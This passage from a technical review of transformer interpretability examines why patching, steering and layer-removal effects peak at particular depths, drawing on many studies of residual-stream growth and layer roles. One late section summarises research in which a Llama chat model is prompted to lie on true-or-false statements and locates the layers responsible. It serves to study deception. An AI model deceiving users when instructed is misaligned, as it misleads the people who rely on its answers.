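Another test examined how the restored states at the subject have their effect. Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs at that token at their corrupted outputs and repeated the sweep. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. The low layers therefore seem to act through the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. (Whether these are also the best layers to edit is a separate question.)

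### How regular the two sites are

The average curve hides a lot of variation between facts. Restoring layer 15 at the last subject token in every prompt gave an average probability of 15.0%, while picking the best layer separately for each prompt gave 19.5%. The effect of restoring a layer therefore probably peaks at another layer for many prompts, although part of the gap comes from picking the highest of 48 noisy scores.

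The position of the decisive token also varies. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, that token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. In other traces, no part of the subject had a strong effect.

Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in smaller GPT-2 models, in GPT-J (28 layers) and in GPT-NeoX (44 layers), but the peak layers differed. In the largest model, the attention sublayers with strong effects appeared earlier in the stack. The 0.67 figure from GPT-2 XL may therefore not apply to other models.

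Changing the type of noise, or also corrupting the token after the subject, left the pattern much the same. But these checks all used noise. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, the MLP peak in the same model was hardly noticeable.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a more direct challenge in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They repeated causal tracing on grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "this student" and the ungrammatical "this students", and could no longer tell an early site from a late one. Many traces of facts also lacked the distinction, and the finding held for both averages and single traces. They accept that different layers handle different phases of the computation, but object to a fixed division of labour in which MLPs recall information and attention copies it.

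Niu and colleagues also used gradients to search for MLP neurons in BERT, an encoder model. The search placed grammatical agreement and facts in the same layers, near the top of the network. Switching off the agreement neurons lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points on four sets of examples, so the method located neurons precisely, but their effect was small. Finlayson and colleagues, whom Niu and colleagues cite, found the upper-middle layers most relevant to subject–verb agreement in GPT and XLNet. Causal tracing, gradients and changes to the prompt have therefore given different results for where models handle grammar, though the models differed too.

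### When information reaches the last token

Information from a question about a story has to travel to the end of the prompt, just as facts about a subject do, and patching can show roughly which layer it arrives at. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 retrieval tasks, in which a model finds an item that matches a request. The tasks included translation, factual recall, code and questions about stories.

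Suppose that one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, and another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. There are three possible results:

- In early layers the copy changes nothing, and the model answers "Bob".
- In middle layers the model answers "Paris". It has taken the question from the first prompt and applied it to the story in the second.
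- In late layers the copy overwrites the finished answer, and the model says "Valencia".

Variengien and Winsor scored each layer by the probability of the combined answer, "Paris" in this example. If they had scored "Valencia" instead, the score would have risen towards the output, as it must when the whole state is patched at the last token. The probability of "Paris" has to be low at both ends of the network, so any peak will lie somewhere in between. The depth of the peak is still informative, and so is its height, because a model need not combine the two prompts at all.

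The models combined them in most cases. In 98 of 106 pairings of model and task, copying the state at the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gave to correct answers. In one version of the story task, the layers where this worked well fell between about 40% and 80% of depth in every model able to do the task. Copying also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the copied state represents what the question means, not just how the prompt ends.

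In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, accuracy on the combined answer jumped from chance to the model's normal level between layers 14 and 15, and the effect was strongest at layer 16 (relative depth 0.50). When the patch was applied at about layer 27 (0.84) or later, the model gave the first prompt's answer instead. Variengien and Winsor suspect that much of the question is interpreted earlier, at its own tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the last token. If so, the peak marks where the information reaches the last token, and the layers that interpret the question could be considerably lower.

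The peak layer depended on the task in most of the models. The best layer was earlier for induction, the task of continuing a repeated pattern of random characters, than for the other tasks. This makes sense because the request is only a few characters to match.

Llama 2 70B was an exception. Its best layers for every task fell in a narrow band (layers 39–43 in the main text, 40–43 in the appendix). The maximum for factual recall, induction and translation was at layer 42 of 80, a relative depth of 0.53, which is inside the upper-middle band but barely above the midpoint. The induction result is somewhat less certain, because the combined answer was generally weak in large models on that task. Variengien and Winsor could not tell whether the narrow band came from the model's size or its architecture. Falcon 40B, the next largest model, had no such band.

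Different inputs can rely on different parts of the model even when the peak layer stays the same. In Pythia-2.8B, two prompts shared on average only 18% of the attention heads and MLPs that made the largest direct contributions to the answer. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83%, so noise explains little of the difference. Some heads helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name. One in layer 22, for instance, responded to Cusco.

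Negation requires a model to combine words, and the attention that carries the negation to the last token peaks in lower layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with affirmative versions that had "indeed" in place of "not".

One test on Llama-3.1-8B replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative prompt, a few neighbouring layers at a time. It kept the attention patterns in other layers fixed and let the MLPs recompute. A second test blocked the last token from attending to anything except itself and the first token. In both tests, attention around layer 14 of 32 (relative depth 0.44) was the most important for getting the answer right. Mistral-7B also depended on middle layers.

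Other stages of the same computation happen at other depths. By layer 4, a classifier could detect the "not" almost perfectly at the negated word. Around layer 14, attention brings a representation of the whole negated phrase to the last token. When Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to these attention outputs, they found words related to the negated meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas". Such words appeared in at least one layer for more than 80% of the prompts.

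The MLPs that then favour the correct answer lie roughly in layers 17 to 25, or 0.53 to 0.78 of the model's depth. Zhou and colleagues found them by comparing each MLP's direct contribution to the two answers' logits in different runs. A researcher who measured only direct contributions from MLPs would therefore report an upper-middle peak for negation, while one who patched attention would report a peak below the midpoint.

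### Where later layers get in the way

Some interventions work best in the upper half of a model because the layers above that point make the output worse. In tests of negation by Zhou and colleagues, for example, the six models answered 92–97% of affirmative prompts correctly but only 45–58% of negated ones. Yet changing a prompt from affirmative to negated shifted the relative probability of the two answers in the right direction at least 95% of the time. The negation therefore affects the models' output, but something else often outweighs it.

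To find the cause of errors on negated prompts, Zhou and colleagues chose a starting layer and restricted attention in that layer and all later ones, so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. The best starting layer was above half depth in all six models, and using it raised accuracy on negated prompts by between 8 and 21 percentage points. They conclude that attention in the middle-to-late layers takes shortcuts based on association, so that "amphibian" brings up "frog" whether or not the prompt has "not" in it.

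The best starting layer is a boundary, though it is easy to misread as a peak of importance above the midpoint. Starting too low removes the attention that carries the negation, while starting too high leaves the shortcuts in place. In Llama-3.1-8B, restricting attention in a small window around layer 14 lowered accuracy sharply, but restricting it around layer 17 (relative depth 0.53) raised accuracy. Restricting it in much later layers made little difference. If the sign of the change were ignored, both regions could be scored as important.

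*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined models that sometimes failed to use information in the prompt, especially when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. In one example, the prompt supported the answer "Google". The logit lens ranked "Google" first at layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

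Their remedy, CaLE, multiplies the residual stream at one layer by a constant α greater than 1. (A variant adds the layer's state to the next few layers instead.) The effect is easy to work out for a model that normalises the input of every sublayer. Let h be the stream at the chosen layer and S the sum of all later contributions. The final state is normally h + S, and amplification changes it to

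αh + S′ = α(h + S′/α)

The final normalisation removes the overall factor of α, leaving the direction of h + S′/α. S′ differs from S because later layers receive altered inputs, but the first sublayer after the intervention produces exactly its usual output, since normalisation also removes the change of length from its input. With α = 5, the later layers therefore count for roughly a fifth of their usual weight, so amplifying a layer has much the same effect as stopping the model there.

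The results fit this account. On questions about altered facts, Llama2-7B gave the exact answer 54.3% of the time. Stopping the model at its best layer raised this to 70.8%, and amplification raised it to 75.0%. Amplification helped most at layers 20–25, about 0.63 to 0.78 of the way through the model, and hurt performance in early layers. Amplifying the output of attention or the MLP alone helped little or not at all.

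Yuan and colleagues chose the layer in two ways: by accuracy on 500 validation questions, and, without using any answers, by finding where adding the context changed the distribution of hidden states most, as measured by KL divergence. Both methods gave the same layer in two of three Llama models and performed similarly in the third.

The layers selected by KL divergence were around 23, 25 and 26. In the two models with 32 layers, those are relative depths of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.81. In the third model, which has 28 layers, they are 0.82, 0.89 and 0.93. At least two of the three selected layers were therefore in the upper-middle band, and the other was close to its upper edge or above it. These layers are the best places to preserve an answer that the model has already formed from the context, but the layers that contributed most to forming it may be lower.

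### An early and nearly flat curve

The clearest counterexample to an upper-middle peak comes from *It's How You Ask*, the study of gender-associated wording. It used GPT-4 to rewrite real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more of the hedges, tag questions and collective words ("we", "our") that earlier research associates with women, and the other was more direct. The study then ran 1,034 pairs through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, copied activations from the direct version into the other, and measured the KL divergence between the patched and original next-token distributions.

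The effect was largest in layers 0 to 7 of 28 and declined slowly, from 6.57 at layer 0 to 5.44 at layer 22. The scores at layer 0 had a standard deviation of 3.4, so with 1,034 independent pairs the standard error of the average would be about 0.1. The decline is about eleven times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. The order of the top layers means much less, because layers 0 and 3 differ by only 0.02. Because the scores vary so much between pairs and the curve is so flat, the peak layer could differ widely from pair to pair.

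The prompts probably explain part of the contrast with the retrieval tasks. Information from a question at the end of a story has to reach the last token before it can affect the answer there. When requests differ in wording throughout, the differences are present from the first layer, so there is less reason to expect a delay.

The procedure could also flatten the curve, as copying the whole state at every position would. The two versions of a request often differ in length, so there is no natural way to match their tokens.

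The size of the effect raises another doubt. If the study used natural logarithms, a divergence of 6.6 means the tokens the model originally favoured became, on a geometric average, about 700 times less likely. That could reflect a real difference in style, since one reply may open with a subject line and the other with "I'd be happy to help". It could also mean that the patch disrupted the model. Copying activations from an unrelated request would help distinguish these explanations, because a disruptive patch should give a similar curve whatever its source.

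### Which peaks lie in the upper-middle layers

The table compares the main results with the band from 0.5 to 0.85.

| Measurement | Relative depth of the peak | In the band? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues: state at the last subject token, scored by probability | 0.31 | No |
| Same study: ten MLPs at the last subject token, scored by probability | 0.35 | No |
| Same study: ten attention sublayers at the last token, scored by probability | 0.67 | Yes |
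| Variengien and Winsor: state at the last token in Llama 2 70B, scored by probability of the combined answer | 0.53 | Just |
| Zhou and colleagues: attention at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, scored by accuracy | 0.44 | No |
| Yuan and colleagues: amplified state in Llama2-7B, scored by exact answers | 0.63–0.78 | Yes |
| *It's How You Ask*: copied activations, scored by KL divergence | 0–0.25 | No |

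Both patching peaks inside the band come from the last token of the prompt, where the model brings together information from earlier positions. Patching at the last token does not always produce a peak in the band, since attention there peaked at 0.44 for negation. The amplification result is also in the band, but it shows where reducing the influence of later layers helps most. All seven rows are averages over many prompts, so they do not show how the peak layers of individual prompts are distributed.

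## The accumulation explanation

One explanation for a peak above the midpoint is that the residual stream accumulates contributions from each layer. After k layers, it holds the sum of the embedding and k contributions. Overwriting the stream at that point discards all k contributions, so overwriting it after layer 24 of 32 discards three times as many as overwriting it after layer 8. If discarding more contributions changes the output more, late interventions should have larger effects than early ones.

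### The state at a layer and the work of that layer

This argument concerns the state of the stream at a layer, not the computation the layer performs. Suppose every layer of an eight-layer model adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, whatever its input. Setting the stream to zero after layer 1 removes 1 point, and doing so after layer 8 removes all 8. Skipping any single layer removes 1 point. The layers do identical work, so the rising curve in the first sweep reflects only how much of the sum the experimenter deleted.

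Something similar happens with vectors. Suppose all contributions have the same length and point in unrelated directions. If an experimenter copies in another prompt's state after k of L layers and holds the later contributions fixed, the cosine similarity between the resulting final state and the other prompt's final state is about k/L. In a 32-layer model, that is 0.25 after layer 8 and 0.75 after layer 24.

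In an ordinary patching experiment, the layers after the patch recompute their outputs, which weakens the effect of accumulation. Accumulation makes no difference when the experimenter copies the states at all positions, because recovery is complete at every depth. It can matter more when the experimenter patches only the last position, because attention in later layers still brings in information from the unpatched positions.

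The argument doesn't apply to every intervention. Skipping a layer or patching its contribution changes one term of the sum at any depth, and steering adds a vector while leaving the earlier terms in place. Even for whole-state interventions, the number of earlier contributions affected keeps growing up to the last layer, so accumulation alone would put the peak there. A peak at a relative depth of 0.7 requires a second influence that weakens interventions in the last layers, such as the shrinking number of layers left to process the change.

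### How fast the stream grows

Accumulation also makes it harder for each new layer to change the stream. If the contributions c(1) to c(l) all have length 1, the squared length of their sum is

‖c(1) + … + c(l)‖² = l + 2 Σ c(i)·c(j), summed over all pairs i < j

When the contributions point in unrelated directions, the dot products average out to zero. The expected squared length is then l, so the stream is about √l long. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives this derivation and concludes that the next layer would need an output about √l long to overwrite the stream. An output of length 1 is 1/√l as long as the stream.

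That ratio falls mostly in the early layers, from 0.5 after four layers to 0.25 after 16 and 0.18 after 32. Between layers 16 and 27, the upper-middle band of a 32-layer model, it falls only from 0.25 to 0.19, so the derivation gives no reason to expect anything special there.

The growth of the residual stream with depth affects how interventions compare. A steering vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the stream in later layers, which favours early layers. Scaling the vector to the length of the stream avoids this, as does patching the whole state, because the replacement is about as long as the state it replaces.

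Real models can depart from both assumptions. Later layers can write longer vectors to compensate, although Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this. In practice, contributions grow with depth, and *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that this growth comes from the learned scaling factors in the models' normalisation steps.

A large early contribution would also hide the growth. If the first layer wrote a vector of length 10 and the next 31 wrote vectors of length 1, the stream would lengthen only from 10 to 11.4. Pythia-410m seems closer to this case. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's first and last layers change the length of the stream a lot, while its middle layers change it little. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues found rapid growth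 in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Normalisation and weak responses

A longer stream vector also makes each layer less sensitive to changes in its input. In the usual design, each sublayer first divides its input by σ, the typical size of the input's entries, so a small change δ in the stream reaches the sublayer as roughly δ/σ. The sublayer's output is then added to the stream, so the derivative of the whole step is I + J, where J is the sublayer's contribution and shrinks as σ grows. When J is close to zero, the layer acts on small changes almost like an identity map.

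Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of later layers to this mechanism. They derive that σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Linear growth matches the square-root derivation above because σ² is proportional to the squared length of the stream.

If σ² grows linearly, the lower limit, σ is about 5.7 times larger after 32 layers than after one. If σ² instead grew by 20% per layer, 32 layers would multiply σ by about 18. The claim that deep layers become almost identity maps therefore depends on growth well above the lower limit. The derivation also assumes that inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed, which may not hold after training. Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence from LLaMA2-7B, where they calculated the derivatives and found that they came closer to the identity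 with depth.

A layer can be insensitive to its input and still be necessary, for instance if later layers depend on a constant vector it adds.

Sun and colleagues also removed layers one at a time. In three models with the usual design (DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B), removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually had little effect on MMLU accuracy. In BERT-Large, which normalises after each addition to the stream, later layers mattered more than early ones. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so the researchers trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. The contrast persisted, which is good evidence that where a model normalises affects which layers do the most damage when removed, at least in small models.

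The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In a 12-layer model, it kept the variance of the final layer's output to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. It also lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a 130-million-parameter model, removing later layers did more damage with the scaling than without it, as expected if those layers were contributing more.

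*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) did not reproduce the change in how models use their depth. LayerNorm Scaling gave no discernible benefit on the paper's three measures, and changes to later layers had smaller downstream effects with it than in the ordinary model.

Lower perplexity with LayerNorm Scaling is weak evidence that late layers are doing more, because the method may improve training for some other reason. Suppose that each sublayer's output is proportional to its input and that the weights do not compensate for the scaling. Contribution l then has length 1/√l, and the squared length of the residual stream after 32 layers is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32, or about 4.06. The last contribution is only 0.09 times as long as the stream, half the ratio in the unscaled case. Scaling slows the stream's growth, but it shrinks the late contributions even more.

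*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested the link with depth by training models of the same width with different numbers of layers. Deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective and more interchangeable. This fits the mechanism, but the deeper models also had more parameters. Depth could also increase both variance and redundancy without either causing the other.

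### The change near the midpoint

The square-root derivation predicts a gradual decline, whereas Csordás and colleagues found an abrupt one. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and used ten GSM8K problems for most measurements. For each layer, they divided the length of the contribution by the length of the stream entering the layer:

‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few. The drop was especially large for attention. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

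If every layer's contribution had the same length, the ratio would fall continuously through the first half of the layers, and by only about 23% between layers 30 and 50. The measured ratio instead stays steady through the first half, which means that early contributions lengthen in step with the stream and compensate for accumulation. The later drop is larger than equal contributions would produce, so it must have another cause, presumably something the model learns.

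The direction of the contributions changes at about the same depth. Through much of the first half of the model, they partly erase what is in the residual stream, and after the midpoint they reinforce it. Hu and colleagues found the same change somewhat later in the model in Qwen2.5.

To find out whether later layers build on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer, s, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. If c(l) is the normal contribution and c′(l) is the contribution after the skip, the score is

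C(s, l) = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Each layer's score was the largest over all token positions and prompts, because some layers may matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed the contributions of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But when every token position was counted, skipping a late layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one.

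Late layers therefore matter for the current prediction but depend little on one another. They resemble the layers in the eight-layer example, each of which adds its own term to a sum. This supports the accumulation argument's claim that the late stream holds finished results.

The results for future tokens were more lopsided. The experiment skipped a layer only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the very top. Higher layers have fewer attention sublayers above them, which accounts for a gradual decline but not for a sharp break halfway up.

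Another of their experiments comes closer to testing accumulation. They replaced one token's entire state with an average state, repeating this for each token at each layer. If the effect depended on how much work the model had already done, the damage would grow with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, on a basic arithmetic prompt, every token mattered about equally until the middle of the model and very little after that. A two-step reasoning question gave a less clear pattern, but still no sign of useful information in the second half.

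A token's state may hold the results of a lot of computation by layer 25, but destroying that state does little harm if no later layer uses it. Accumulation is therefore a poor explanation for peaks at earlier token positions. It could still explain peaks at the last position, where the model uses the state to predict the next token.

Qwen3-32B is an exception and perhaps the best case for the accumulation explanation. Its early layers contribute less than its late ones, and they seem to add information to the stream without building on each other. The model starts to combine information across tokens at around layer 40 of 64, a relative depth of 0.63, where a single layer carries most of the earlier features to later tokens. Overwriting the stream just below that layer would erase what many layers had added before the model had used it, which could plausibly produce an upper-middle peak.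 The smaller Qwen 3 models behaved more like Llama, though their two halves differed less.

Training also affects how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained some small models to predict both arithmetic questions and their answers, and others to predict only the answers. The models trained only on answers used more of their layers, even when the architecture was the same. The comparison relies on inspecting four examples, but it suggests that the sum in the residual stream does not alone determine where useful computation ends.

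The weakness of late layers extends beyond language models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) applied the same skipping method to 26 protein models from seven families. These models process sequences of amino acids, and many learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence instead of predicting what comes next. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation. In ESM3, however, the earliest layers had the weakest effects, so the pattern is common in transformers but not inevitable.

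### Layers that partly cancel the one below

A layer can remove part of what the previous layer added to the stream, which the accumulation argument does not account for. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), contributions from neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly similar.

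A value of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 dimensions, where the similarity between random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Real layer outputs are less varied than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired outputs drawn independently from each layer's distribution. Against that baseline, a typical correction was still about three standard deviations from the mean. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and had begun to appear by 21% of the way through.

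They then tested whether each layer responds directly to the one below. Doubling a layer's contribution to the next layer's input made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote a vector that pointed partly in the direction of the removed contribution. This effect resembles self-repair and was strongest in the earlier layers.

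This correction changes the growth calculation less than one might expect. With 32 contributions of length 1 and a similarity of −0.2 between neighbours, the squared length of the sum is

32 + 2 × 31 × (−0.2) = 19.6

The stream's length is 4.4 instead of 5.7, but it still grows as the square root of depth. Slight similarity between distant layers would matter more, because distant pairs far outnumber neighbouring ones. If each of the 465 non-neighbouring pairs had a similarity of 0.05, the squared length would rise to 66.1 and the stream's length to 8.1. In a deep enough model, the length would then grow in proportion to depth. The square-root law therefore holds only if distant layers are nearly independent.

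The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer responds to small changes along the strongest components of one layer's contribution. Where a correction occurred, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change, and +0.5, which enlarges it by half. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this.

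Corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so overwriting the stream there partly replaces material that the next layer would have removed anyway. More of the material overwritten in the last third would have reached the output. This gives the accumulation explanation some support, but the evidence is indirect because the scaling experiment changed a layer's own contribution and did not copy in the state from another prompt.

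### Many layers doing similar work

Liu and colleagues' account of depth resembles the eight-layer example. They propose that most middle layers make similar, noisy improvements to the prediction and that the model benefits from averaging out their errors. If L layers make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average falls as 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as 1/L.

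They fit about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a family trained in many sizes, and found a loss term proportional to 1/L raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. This is consistent with a power of 1, although the uncertainty is wide. They also trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer network. The power was close to 1 when the 128 layers had unrelated weights, but it approached 3 after enough training when the layers all had the same weights, which made the target change smoothly with depth. They take this as evidence that language models average over layers instead of following a smooth path in small steps.

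The internal measurements fit averaging in some respects. In Pythia-410m, 99.6% of tokens received fairly even updates across the middle layers, and neighbouring updates had little correlation. Nearly all of the exceptions checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which a middle layer rotated the residual stream was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

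These angles do not fit the simple growth derivation. With independent contributions of length 1, layer l would turn the stream by an angle of about 1/√l, so the angles would shrink through the network and their average over L layers would fall only as 1/√L. Doubling the number of layers would then reduce the average angle by 29%, whereas an average proportional to 1/L would fall by 50%. In real models, the size of the updates appears to depend on the number of layers.

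If the averaging account is right, replacing the state after k layers replaces k of the L estimates, as the accumulation argument says. A sweep over states would therefore tend to peak at the end. But removing any one middle layer would have about the same effect as removing any other, so a sweep over contributions would have no reliable peak between the first and last layers. Averaging supports the reasoning behind accumulation, but it would not produce an upper-middle peak.

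The accumulation explanation also leaves some layers unexplained. Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers turn the residual stream by much larger angles than the rest, and they accept that layers may form groups with different functions. When they repeated the causal tracing experiment on the Space Needle prompt in Pythia-12b, they found two groups of important states. Nepal and colleagues found that individual layers are critical for mathematics, which fits poorly with averaging over the whole middle of the network.

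### Changing the residual connection

If adding all contributions into a single sum weakens late layers, combining them differently should change how much influence those layers have. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, varying the number of layers while keeping the total size nearly constant. Two designs clearly benefited from extra depth: attention residuals, which let each sublayer use all earlier outputs, and hyper-connections, which use several parallel streams.

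Wang and colleagues used the skipping score C(s, l) to measure influence between layers in the 32-layer models. They left out skips in the first quarter of the network, where nearly every design shows strong effects, and counted how many of the remaining scores exceeded 0.45. They also swapped pairs of layers in the same region and counted how often the loss changed by more than 15%.

| Design | Skipping scores above 0.45 | Swaps that changed the loss by more than 15% | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
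| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | About 1% | About 8% | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention residuals | About 16% | About 46% | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | About 7% | About 35% | 2.729 | 2.699 |

In the standard design, making the model deeper and narrower raised the loss, and skipping a later layer rarely affected the layers above it strongly. With either alternative, making the model deeper and narrower lowered the loss, and later layers were more influential and less interchangeable. The weakness of late layers therefore comes at least partly from how a model combines its layers' contributions, and is not inevitable in a deep model.

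The results give less support to the specific claim that growth in the stream's length is responsible. LayerNorm Scaling and a design that normalises each sublayer's input and output both control the size of what layers write, but neither produced many strong late effects. Two designs that normalise after each addition also produced few, although Sun and colleagues had found that this placement made later layers more important. The findings may differ partly because the studies used different measures, since removing a layer can lower accuracy without changing what other layers write.

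Access to distinct earlier results may matter more than the length of the stream. In a constrained version of hyper-connections, the parallel streams ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. The model no longer improved consistently with depth, and swapping its layers had less effect. Later layers can get little more from several streams that carry almost the same information than from one.

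The percentages are easier to interpret as a comparison than as amounts of influence, because they depend on the thresholds and "late" here includes everything after the first quarter. Even with attention residuals, 84% of the skipping scores were below 0.45. The score may also measure something slightly different in that design, because each sublayer makes a new mix of its sources, so consecutive states differ by more than one layer's output.

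Wang and colleagues removed single layers from models of the three designs and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. None of the designs showed an upper-middle peak. Removing the first layer had by far the largest effect in the standard and hyper-connection models. The model with attention residuals was sensitive to removal over a wider range of layers, especially the first and last.

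Patching the whole state in a model with attention residuals would test the accumulation explanation more directly. Overwriting the state at one layer would leave the earlier outputs available to every later sublayer, so the effect of patching should increase less with depth than it does in a model with a single running sum.

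## The output-nearness explanation and tests that separate the two

The other explanation for a peak above the midpoint is that later states are closer to the form that the unembedding converts into token scores. A change near the top of the stack can therefore alter the scores directly, while a change near the bottom usually has to pass through many layers that convert it to that form, and some of those layers may cancel it. This explanation also covers steering and patching a single layer's contribution, whereas the accumulation argument applies only to interventions that overwrite the whole stream.

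### What nearness to the output means

Late layers do not have a shorter path to the output, because the residual connection carries every layer's contribution to the final state. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector δ to the stream at the last position after layer l and holds all later contributions at their normal values. The final state changes by exactly δ, whatever l is. If σ is the scale of the final normalisation, treated as fixed, and u(r) is the unembedding vector of token r, the logit difference between the answer r and a competitor r′ changes by

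ΔLD = [u(r) − u(r′)] · δ / σ

The layer number does not appear in this formula. The same vector has the same direct effect after layer 2 as after layer 30.

Depth matters because layers at different depths write vectors that point in different directions, and "nearness" refers to how closely those directions align with u(r) − u(r′). For a δ of a given length, the direct effect is proportional to the cosine of the angle between δ and u(r) − u(r′). If an early layer's δ had a cosine of 0.02 and a late layer's δ of the same length had a cosine of 0.2, the late layer would have ten times the direct effect.

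We should expect late contributions to point towards tokens because only the unembedding uses the last layer's output. That layer can therefore reduce the model's prediction error only by changing token scores. Many later layers can use an early layer's contribution, so it can be useful without pointing towards any token.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, used hidden Markov models to look for late-layer states in output form. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each one. To predict the next symbol well, a language model has to infer the probable hidden state from the symbols so far. Dai and colleagues applied the unembedding to each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and added up the probability on symbols the task allowed. They conclude that the later layers "live in the output space". This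 measure shows that a late-layer state has the right format for an answer, but not that it favours the right symbol.

Dai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the results of a patching experiment, in which they copied the model's activations at the current position from one sequence into another. When the symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, copying failed in layers 0 to 2 but worked in later layers. When the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state, copying worked in the early layers too.

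The contrast between the two settings suggests that copying the early states failed in only one of them because of where the information was located. The form of those states cannot by itself explain the difference, since the unembedding is the same in both settings. In the first few layers, the state at the current position mostly reflects the latest symbol, which is enough to settle the prediction in one setting but not in the noisy one. A probe could already recover the probable hidden state from those early layers in the noisy setting, but later layers could still read the original history at the other positions and override the patch.

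In another experiment that supports this reading, they overwrote the positions just before the current one and left the current one unchanged. Overwriting one position had little effect, but overwriting four to six was often enough to transfer the prediction in the noisy setting, particularly in later layers. The later layers were evidently still collecting information from the context as well as preparing the output.

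### Which layers write the answer

Direct logit attribution measures each layer's alignment with the output. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, applied it to the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They gave the model easy true-or-false statements, with system prompts that either asked for honest answers or told it to lie. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when asked to be honest and less than 5% when told to lie.

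For each layer, they calculated how much the attention output directly raised the logit of the correct answer over the incorrect one. Layers before 40 contributed little or nothing, and layers 40 to 45 began to contribute. Most of the direct increase came from layers 45 to 75, between 0.56 and 0.94 of the model's depth. That range starts in the upper-middle band and extends well past it.

Patching gave a very different location. Campbell and colleagues copied attention outputs for the last 25 tokens from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Those layers are at relative depths of 0.24 to 0.29, far below the layers that write the answer.

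Other measurements pointed to layers 19–23. Classifiers that detected true statements under the honest prompt often worked under the lying prompt too, but only in lower layers. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%, meaning they were reliably wrong. The model may first estimate whether a statement is true and then reverse the result. Erasing information about truth from five layers at a time also did the most damage at layers 19–23 and 25–29.

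Much of the gap between the two locations probably reflects the difference between direct and total effects, but token position also contributes. In a follow-up, Campbell and colleagues patched only the 46 attention heads in layers 19–23 that seemed to matter, and varied the number of tokens they patched. On one set of statements, patching the last token alone raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching the last 25 tokens raised it to 83.0%. The early layers therefore act largely through earlier tokens, whereas direct writing can happen only at the token where the model gives its answer.

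Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, also found that direct writing was mostly late, and they warn that their method may exaggerate this. They studied how models answer a question from one relevant sentence in a long text when the question and the sentence share no words. For an attention head that reads position j, the score is

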